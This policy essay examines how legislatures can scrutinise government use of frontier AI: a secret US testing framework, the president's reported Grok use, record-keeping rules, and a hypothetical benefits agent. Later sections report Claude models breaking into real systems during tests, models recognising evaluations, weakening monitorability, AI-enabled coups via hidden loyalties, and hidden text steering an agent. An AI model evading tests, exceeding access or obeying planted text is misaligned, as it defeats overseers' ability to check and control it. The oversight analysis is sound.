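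The public knows about the framework's contents only from similar anonymous sources. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applied only to closed models, which developers do not release for anyone to download, that were state of the art and posed national security risks. Nobody had clearly defined "state of the art". In September they told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Even the companies that had seen the framework were largely working from memory, though they had received a draft and sent back their changes.

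People who used the Freedom of Information Act did no better than the senators. The legal group Protect Democracy requested the text, the list of participants and the legal basis on 7 August, and sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy (2026) argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks, because Congress had a related decision to make as early as 30 September. The White House science office responded quickly with 132 pages. Almost all of the text was redacted, and the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

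The two sides agreed in September on releasing more information. But in early November, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Gold (2026) reported on 6 October, in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, that two Democratic senators had written to the administration about industry's influence on the framework. It is unclear whether they or the five senators who wrote in August received a private reply. The November refusal suggests that they did not get the text, unless the White House was willing to show senators a text it withheld from a court opponent.

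The administration's main argument for secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, is that the tests contain classified material. This is a strong argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. The executive order classified the process of measuring models' hacking abilities, and publishing that process could help hostile governments or let developers train models to pass the tests. Companies also have a fair claim to confidentiality when they hand over unreleased products, and a voluntary scheme needs their cooperation.

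But this does not explain why the legal authority or the appeals process must be secret. The August letter had asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which offered a way round the problem. In a September letter to the White House, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) added that secrecy favours the largest developers, because smaller ones cannot read the rules. The changes that companies proposed to the draft would be the best evidence on the two senators' question about industry influence, and a committee could read them without seeing any of the tests.

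### The President's reported use of Grok

On 1 October the news site TechCrunch covered reports that Trump had used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for advice on his duties. He had allegedly "spent hours" talking to it at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

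On 29 October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking members of the Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump. Wilkinson reports that they requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November on the White House's chatbot contracts, its security safeguards, who could see the data, and how staff preserved their prompts and the chatbot's answers. They also asked about past incidents that had raised concerns. They relied on press reports, which they did not treat as proven, and wrote that "if" the president was relying on chatbot advice, Americans had a right to know.

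House Democrats had done the same in 2025, when they wrote to the GSA about its testing of Grok only after the news site FedScoop revealed it.

Raskin and Garcia argued that the conversations fall under the Presidential Records Act, a 1978 law that makes a president's official papers public property. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in April 2026 that the act was unconstitutional, according to the House Democrats' Litigation Task Force (2026). Good Morning America reported that David Warrington, the White House counsel, argued that the presidency had existed for 200 years without Congress intruding on its rights in this way. A spokesperson said the White House's new policy would preserve important records.

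Presidents did own their papers until the 1970s, and they have good reason to want to ask naive questions in private. But the constitutional argument is weaker than Warrington suggests, because in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a law that took control of Richard Nixon's papers. On 20 May 2026 a federal judge ordered the White House Office, the National Security Council and the president's advisers to comply fully with the act, according to DRG News (2026), which does not list the president among those covered by the order. The case was still open in August, when House Democrats filed a brief.

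A claim of confidentiality would also be harder to defend here than for a conversation with an aide, because Musk no longer worked for the government and his company may have kept the text. If Trump was using Musk's account, the White House may have had no copy to preserve. It is unclear whether the White House gave the briefing.

### What the AI inventories disclose

Most federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, without a legislator having to ask for it. Trump introduced the requirement by executive order in 2020, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Neither the German government nor the contributors to the British register have a similar legal duty. The first version of the 2024 inventory had more than 1,700 entries, and agencies marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

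An entry describes a system's purpose, its outputs and the stage it has reached. The agency must also decide whether the system is "high-impact", meaning that officials use its output as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. An agency could use that test to play down a tool that only advises officials, much as the British science department's wording allowed, but it must still list the tool.

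The inventories also show how frontier models are spreading. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted 282 uses of generative AI in 11 agencies' inventories for 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. FedScoop's reporters have used the inventories to track Grok's adoption across departments. According to Wilkinson, the health and treasury departments and the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, use it to some extent.

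The inventories would not have provided the information requested in the letters of 2026. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish them, so they omit military targeting and intelligence analysis. A president's own conversations with a chatbot would not appear either. Where agencies do report, an entry for a general-purpose chatbot has the same weakness as Germany's KIPITZ entry. The inventories are most useful to legislators deciding which agency to question.

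### Subpoenas after January 2027

In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Democrats looked increasingly likely to win both chambers in the midterm elections. In November, Reuters described the result as a Democratic victory. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and a House majority gives the party every committee chair there. Raskin and Garcia would be in line to chair the committees where they are now ranking members. If the committees adopt their usual rules, each chair could then sign a subpoena for the information that the White House was free to withhold in November.

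A Democratic majority in the Senate would put Warner, Reed and Coons in line for similar posts, but it would change less than one in the House because Senate chairs often need a committee vote or the ranking member's consent to issue a subpoena. Coons could also use the subcommittee that writes the defence budget to attach reporting requirements to the money, though the president would have to sign the bill.

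Garcia began preparing before the vote, demanding in August that agencies preserve their records, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026). That was a sensible first step, since missing files had limited even the second Dutch inquiry. The October letter, the clearest guide to what he and Raskin want on AI, also starts with preserving records.

A subpoena to the White House could take years to produce anything. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. The administration fought it in court, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. The Justice Department, which would be responsible for prosecuting anyone who defied a new subpoena, has sided with the president on the records law.

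Companies may be quicker to comply, because they have less reason to fight Congress on the president's behalf. The developers that commented on the draft framework should still have their proposed changes, even if they did not keep the final text. The eight Pentagon suppliers have their own copies of the contracts, though parts may be classified. xAI may have the Grok conversations, but a subpoena for them would face a harder legal test. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about subpoenas to Trump's accountants and banks, the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress needs a president's personal papers, whether it could get the information elsewhere and whether it has asked for more than it needs. A demand limited to conversations about official decisions, such as the one about Venezuela, would be more likely to pass that test than a demand for all of Trump's conversations.

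## What the same powers could show about frontier AI in government

The letters Democrats sent in 2026 concerned air strikes, secret contracts and a president's conversations with a chatbot, but most government use of frontier models is more ordinary. The largest example is probably GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website where military and civilian staff use commercial models for office work such as writing job descriptions and reports.

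The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Six months later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). On 31 August the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. All three models can handle sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

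Michael's claim of 1.5 million users "every day" is doubtful. In April another official, Jacob Glassman, had counted 1.2 million separate users, and the Pentagon announced on 1 May that 1.3 million people had used the tools over five months. Michael's figure is in line with those totals, so it is probably the number of people who had ever used the site. A written question about the number of users on an average working day would resolve this, but a member of the minority in Congress would have to ask it by letter.

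These numbers come from speeches and press releases because the Defense Department does not have to publish an AI inventory. Michael also told a think tank audience that the military still drew up its target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help decide when to strike. After the senators' letter about the Minab strike, Congress has good reason to ask for the documents behind that claim.

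### A hypothetical benefits agent

To see what each power could reveal, suppose that a benefits ministry runs an AI agent built on a commercial frontier model rented from the developer. When a claimant uploads a document, the agent opens the claimant's file, looks up their earnings and recommends paying the claim, asking for more evidence or referring the case to fraud investigators. An official then approves or rejects the recommendation. Ministry staff wrote the agent's instructions in ordinary language and revise them every few weeks. Welfare groups have noticed that people with irregular pay are losing their benefits, and an opposition legislator wants to know whether the agent is the cause.

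The table shows what the legislator could learn if the ministry complied, though the earlier cases show that this assumption is optimistic. An order for documents here covers papers the government holds, while a subpoena can also apply to the supplier.

| Fact | Written question | Order for documents | Subpoena | Sworn inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes, if the wording covers tools that only advise | Yes, from project papers | Yes | Yes |
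| Purpose | Yes, in outline | Yes, from the business case | Yes | Yes, including aims nobody wrote down |
| Supplier and cost | Partly; the minister may call prices commercial | Yes, from the contract, perhaps redacted | Yes, from either party | Yes |
| Model version and instructions | Partly; the current version, rarely the instructions | Yes, if the ministry kept old versions | Yes; the supplier may also have the dates of updates | Yes; staff can explain the changes |
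| Test results | Partly; a summary the ministry chooses | Yes, for the ministry's own tests | Yes, including the supplier's | Yes; the testers can explain them |
| Activity logs | No; only whether they exist | Partly; a sample without claimants' names | Partly; includes the supplier's copies | Partly; deleted logs are lost |
| Errors | Partly; only those the ministry counts | Partly; complaints and appeals | Partly; adds the supplier's incident reports | Partly; staff can describe unrecorded errors |
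| Behaviour in untested situations | No | No | No | No, unless the inquiry commissions new tests |

The legislator should start with written questions, since they don't require a vote and can establish the first three facts. One question should be how long the ministry keeps the agent's logs. If the answer is 30 days, the legislator should ask the ministry to preserve them before doing anything else.

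Errors are harder to count because the ministry may not know which recommendations were wrong. It can probably report how many recommendations officials rejected and how many decisions claimants overturned on appeal. If officials rejected almost none and appeals often succeeded, the officials were probably approving whatever the agent proposed.

A frontier model differs most from Robodebt in the last row. Anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could work out what it would do to a person with any pattern of earnings. Knowing the agent's instructions does not make this possible, because they can produce different results with a different model or a differently worded payslip. The only way to find out how the agent treats an untested kind of claimant is to run it on such claimants, real or invented. Documents can show whether the ministry ever did this.

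Many governments rent their models from American companies, and a parliament outside the United States would also struggle to enforce a subpoena against a company with no office in its country. Its best sources may then be the contract and whatever the ministry received from the supplier.

### Models change and logs disappear

The second Dutch inquiry never received the childcare model it was examining. A ministry that rents a frontier model does not have a copy to hand over. The developer can update or retire the model, and staff may switch to a competitor's, as GenAI.mil users have been able to do since August.

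A ministry can at least record which version of a model it used. Britain's science department (DSIT) does this for Parlex, a research tool for civil servants. *Parlex*, DSIT's entry in the government's AI register, lists the tool's model as the 6 August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was 16 months old when the department published the entry. But a register entry gives the version in use when someone last edited it. To examine one person's claim, a legislator needs the version and instructions that applied on the day of the decision.

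Logs of what the system did are even easier to lose. On 21 August 2026 the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued federal agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether material becomes a record depends on how the agency uses it afterwards, for example whether staff rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in the agency's own systems. A saved prompt that colleagues share for official purposes is probably a record, but research results that nobody uses probably are not. Text that stays only on a supplier's platform does not necessarily count as something the agency has "received". Commercial products such as Gemini and ChatGPT are not records unless the agency significantly modifies them.

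If the hypothetical ministry were an American agency, the agent's final recommendation would almost certainly be a record, because an official relied on it. The agent's earlier steps would have less protection, because NARA lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create another record, as soon as the later one exists. The ministry could treat the agent's search results and notes as intermediary and delete them once it had sent the decision letter. The claimant's file would then contain the decision but no evidence that a misread payslip had led to it.

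The ministry's lawyers could also reach the opposite conclusion from the same guidance, because it requires record-keeping policies to protect the rights of people affected by government and to allow "a proper scrutiny by the Congress". NARA leaves the choice mainly to each agency, which Wilkinson notes is open to many interpretations.

NARA's approach is sensible for the five uses it lists: asking questions, summarising documents, drafting, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. Archives have never kept every rough note, and few people would want them to keep every abandoned query. But none of these uses involves an agent that opens files and acts on what it finds. In April, Glassman had said that GenAI.mil users had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). NARA says it may issue more guidance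 as new uses emerge.

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* takes a similar line on finished documents, applying the same retention rules to a routine financial report written with AI as to one an official writes unaided. That is reasonable for the document itself, but it doesn't account for an inquiry years later into how the report was produced. If an official wrote the report, a committee can call that official and ask how they reached their conclusions, as the Dutch committee did with Sandra Palmen. A committee can't call an AI agent as a witness, and although it could ask the model, the answer would be newly generated, possibly by a different version, and the committee would still need the log to check it. Logs therefore matter more for an agent's work than rough notes do for an official's.

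### Evidence that the developer holds

Even a cooperative supplier may not know the full answer to a legislator's question. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August, while assembling material for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January.

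The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding any more cases as serious. If, in July, a committee had demanded a list of every such incident, the company's honest answer would have missed one. The committee could not have checked that answer by reading all the transcripts itself. With that many transcripts, a committee has to rely on an AI model to choose what it reads, and the supplier's search tool may use the model under investigation.

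Outside experts also depend on what a developer lets them see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company had not intended. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The researchers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its published evidence suggested. A legislator with only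 the public version would have formed too favourable a view.

In November METR published the results of a second project, for which it had far more access. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Parliaments could copy this arrangement. When the Victorian government withheld a paper, it tabled a schedule that served part of the same purpose, but the schedule did not come from someone who had read the paper and could report whether it mattered.

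The same project shows why a developer's summary is a poor substitute for outside review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A minister who passed on Anthropic's conclusion would have left out that disagreement.

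Test results are hard to interpret because models can recognise tests and may behave better in them than they would at work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. AISI's researchers also expect oversight to get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

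A model's ability to notice that it is being tested probably matters less for the benefits agent than for the dangers METR was studying. The agent's most likely fault is misreading irregular payslips, and noticing a test would not help it read them. The ministry could run the agent on several thousand old claims that experienced staff had already checked, and compare the results. A legislator should ask for that comparison, broken down by type of claimant, before asking for the developer's general safety tests. The general tests become more important if the agent can stop payments or change records by itself.

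### When AI drafts the answers

Governments are also using AI in their dealings with legislators. Michael said staff could load their papers into GenAI.mil and get a draft of an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Glassman said a short-staffed team used the tool for a report, which he did not name, and told him about a week later that it was the best they had written in five years.

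Both are anecdotes from officials who were promoting the tool, and in Glassman's case the people who praised the report had written it. Nobody has published a comparison of AI-drafted reports with earlier ones. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, concluded that the quality of the work was still unclear. To find out, Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to check a sample of reports against their sources.

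AI would save the Pentagon time on its reports to Congress, but not much for an organisation of its size. The Pentagon had to write about 1,400 of these reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Rogelberg quotes. If each one took 200 hours and AI cut that to five, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 140 full-time staff. This is a rough estimate because reports vary a great deal. Saving 140 salaries would not justify many false statements to Congress, which sets the defence budget.

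Speed helps legislators too, since governments often answer them late. Without it, Glassman's team might have had to tell Congress that there would be no report. A model that searches every file in an hour could also find facts that ministers now say are "not held centrally", which would remove one of the most common excuses in the cases so far.

A fluent AI draft may hide gaps in what a department knows. Dutch officials found their ministry's errors about the CAF 11 case only when they had to draw up a timeline themselves. Someone who only checks a finished draft may not read the files closely enough to notice such errors. Blame also becomes harder to assign. The British rule on resignation applies only to ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament, and a minister who unknowingly repeats a false statement generated by a model has not done so. Departments could deal with much of this by naming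 the official who checked each answer and linking every figure to its source.

Parlex, the British tool, is a more cautious use of the same technology. It searches parliamentary debates, laws, court rulings and past written questions by meaning as well as keyword. A language model then summarises the results with links to the originals. Ministers' private offices use it to prepare for debates and brief ministers on what members have said. About 400 civil servants were trying it when the science department published the register entry in December 2025. The entry does not list drafting answers to members among the tool's uses. It warns that summaries may be inaccurate or lack context, and tells users to treat them as a starting point. The department had not finished evaluating the tool, so the entry contains no accuracy figures.

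Every source Parlex uses is public, so a wrong summary is fairly easy to catch, and Parliament could give its members an equivalent tool. At present, the departments that answer MPs' questions have a better search tool than the MPs do. With an equivalent, an MP could compare what different ministers have said about the same subject, and might quickly have noticed the conflicting figures for the size of the AI register.

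### Proposed remedies

Two American senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, have proposed that the Pentagon's AI suppliers report to it regularly. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices, who has access to their models' parameters, and any past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt, and certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding it material.

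The bill would create new records that a later subpoena could reach, and regular certification suits products that change often. But the reports go to the Pentagon, so Congress would still have to get them from a department that has been refusing to show senators its contracts. Congress could fix this by adding a clause that sends a copy of each report to the armed services committees, in classified form if necessary. The seven-day limit starts only when the company decides that a problem is material, so the company has a reason to delay that decision. The bill also concentrates on risks from suppliers, so it would do little to explain an error like the misidentified ship if the fault lay in how the military used a model that worked as its developer intended. The senators will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January.

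A duty to keep logs would do more for the benefits case. OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*, an article on a trade site about government contracts, proposes that agencies keep full session logs for chatbots, and records of inputs, outputs and policy for automated decisions such as benefit approvals. Jünger and Rupp (2026) provide the best short list of what an agent's log should contain. In *Agentische KI und vollständige Verwaltungsentscheidungsprozesse in der Bundesverwaltung*, they asked in the German Bundestag how inputs, intermediate steps, tool use, retrieved data, model versions and outputs would stay open to checking. The log should also record the official's own changes, because they show whether human review had any effect.

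Full logs would contain a lot of personal information, which hackers could steal and officials could misuse. That is a reason to encrypt them and set a date for deletion. Under Robodebt, people had to produce payslips much older than the department had told them to keep. In fairness, the ministry should have to keep its own logs for at least as long as it can reclaim money from a claimant.

Access to a developer's records is easiest to settle in the contract, because a ministry has most influence over a supplier before it signs. A clause could require the developer to announce changes to the model, keep test results and answer questions from the legislature's auditors. Without such a clause, a ministry can truthfully reply to an order for documents that it has no right to them. Large buyers will find it easier to obtain these terms than small ones, and developers will object to opening their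 records to every parliament whose government is a customer. One agreed standard for all departments would reduce the burden on both sides. The clause should give auditors the right of access directly, because one that only the ministry can invoke is of little use to an opposition.

Auditors are probably the best people to use this power. They stay in post between elections, they can already inspect departments, and they are used to handling confidential material. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted government AI systems without any parliamentary order. Auditors could also run the agent on their own test cases, which a demand for documents does not allow. Most would need to hire people who know how to test models, and the ministry would need to keep a working version of the agent available.

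Legislatures also need some technical staff, at least to tell auditors what to look for. The US Congress had such staff in its Office of Technology Assessment, which it defunded in 1995. A few technical staff could have turned the senators' question about undisclosed targeting failures into a request for specific logs and error reports. Such a small group could not match a developer's research teams, but METR's reviews show that a few outsiders with good access can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning.

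Closed sessions suit material that really is sensitive, such as security tests or an agent's exact instructions. But members cannot publicly use what they hear in them, and a government can satisfy a committee in private without changing anything. A committee could borrow METR's terms and publish a statement of which kinds of evidence it saw, which it did not, and whether the secret evidence changed its conclusions.

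### Who controls the instructions

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives legislators a reason to examine government AI even when it makes no mistakes. Anyone who tries to seize power has so far needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The paper argues that sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead. It warns about systems that leaders have made loyal to themselves, loyalties that a developer has hidden in a model, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems. It recommends stronger oversight of frontier AI projects, with technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. It also recommends rules that keep government AI from serving partisan interests, and more than one supplier for military systems.

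The argument is about systems that could replace much of a state's workforce, and a tool for drafting benefit letters is a long way from that. Armies and courts would also have to let AI take over the relevant tasks. But the information that would reveal such a change is easy to collect early. A legislature could ask who may change an agent's instructions, who approves the change, and whether the log records it. For the benefits agent, the answers would show whether a minister's political adviser could tell it to be stricter with one region's claimants before an election. The legislature could obtain such instructions by ordering the government to hand over documents, but those documents would not reveal a loyalty that the developer had hidden in the model. Detecting it would require the kind of testing that the experts already find difficult.

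### The case against disclosure

Some of this information would be dangerous to publish. A claimant who knew the benefits agent's exact instructions could hide text in an uploaded document to steer the agent towards approval. Secrecy is therefore more reasonable here than it was for the British model's error rates, but a committee could read the instructions in private without creating this danger. The risk of tampering is even more serious for military systems.

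Another objection is that disclosure will slow useful adoption. Rogelberg cites research by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which found that staff shortages, procurement and funding problems, a cautious culture and low public trust held back American agencies. Eleven small agencies accounted for only 2% of the government's reported AI uses in 2025, and more paperwork could stop such agencies from trying AI. A claimant who waits weeks because a ministry has no modern software is also harmed, but no inquiry will investigate that harm. Michael attributes GenAI.mil's growth to clearing up confusion about which tools staff could use and under what rules.

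The objection is strongest against rules that treat every use alike. Neither NARA nor a legislature has much reason to want a five-year log of someone asking Gemini to improve a job description. But when an agent helps decide whether a family gets its benefit this month, keeping its records costs little compared with repaying people wronged by its errors. Brookings also lists low public trust as an obstacle, and a ministry is more likely to overcome it by showing a legislature its agent's error rates than by asking to be trusted.
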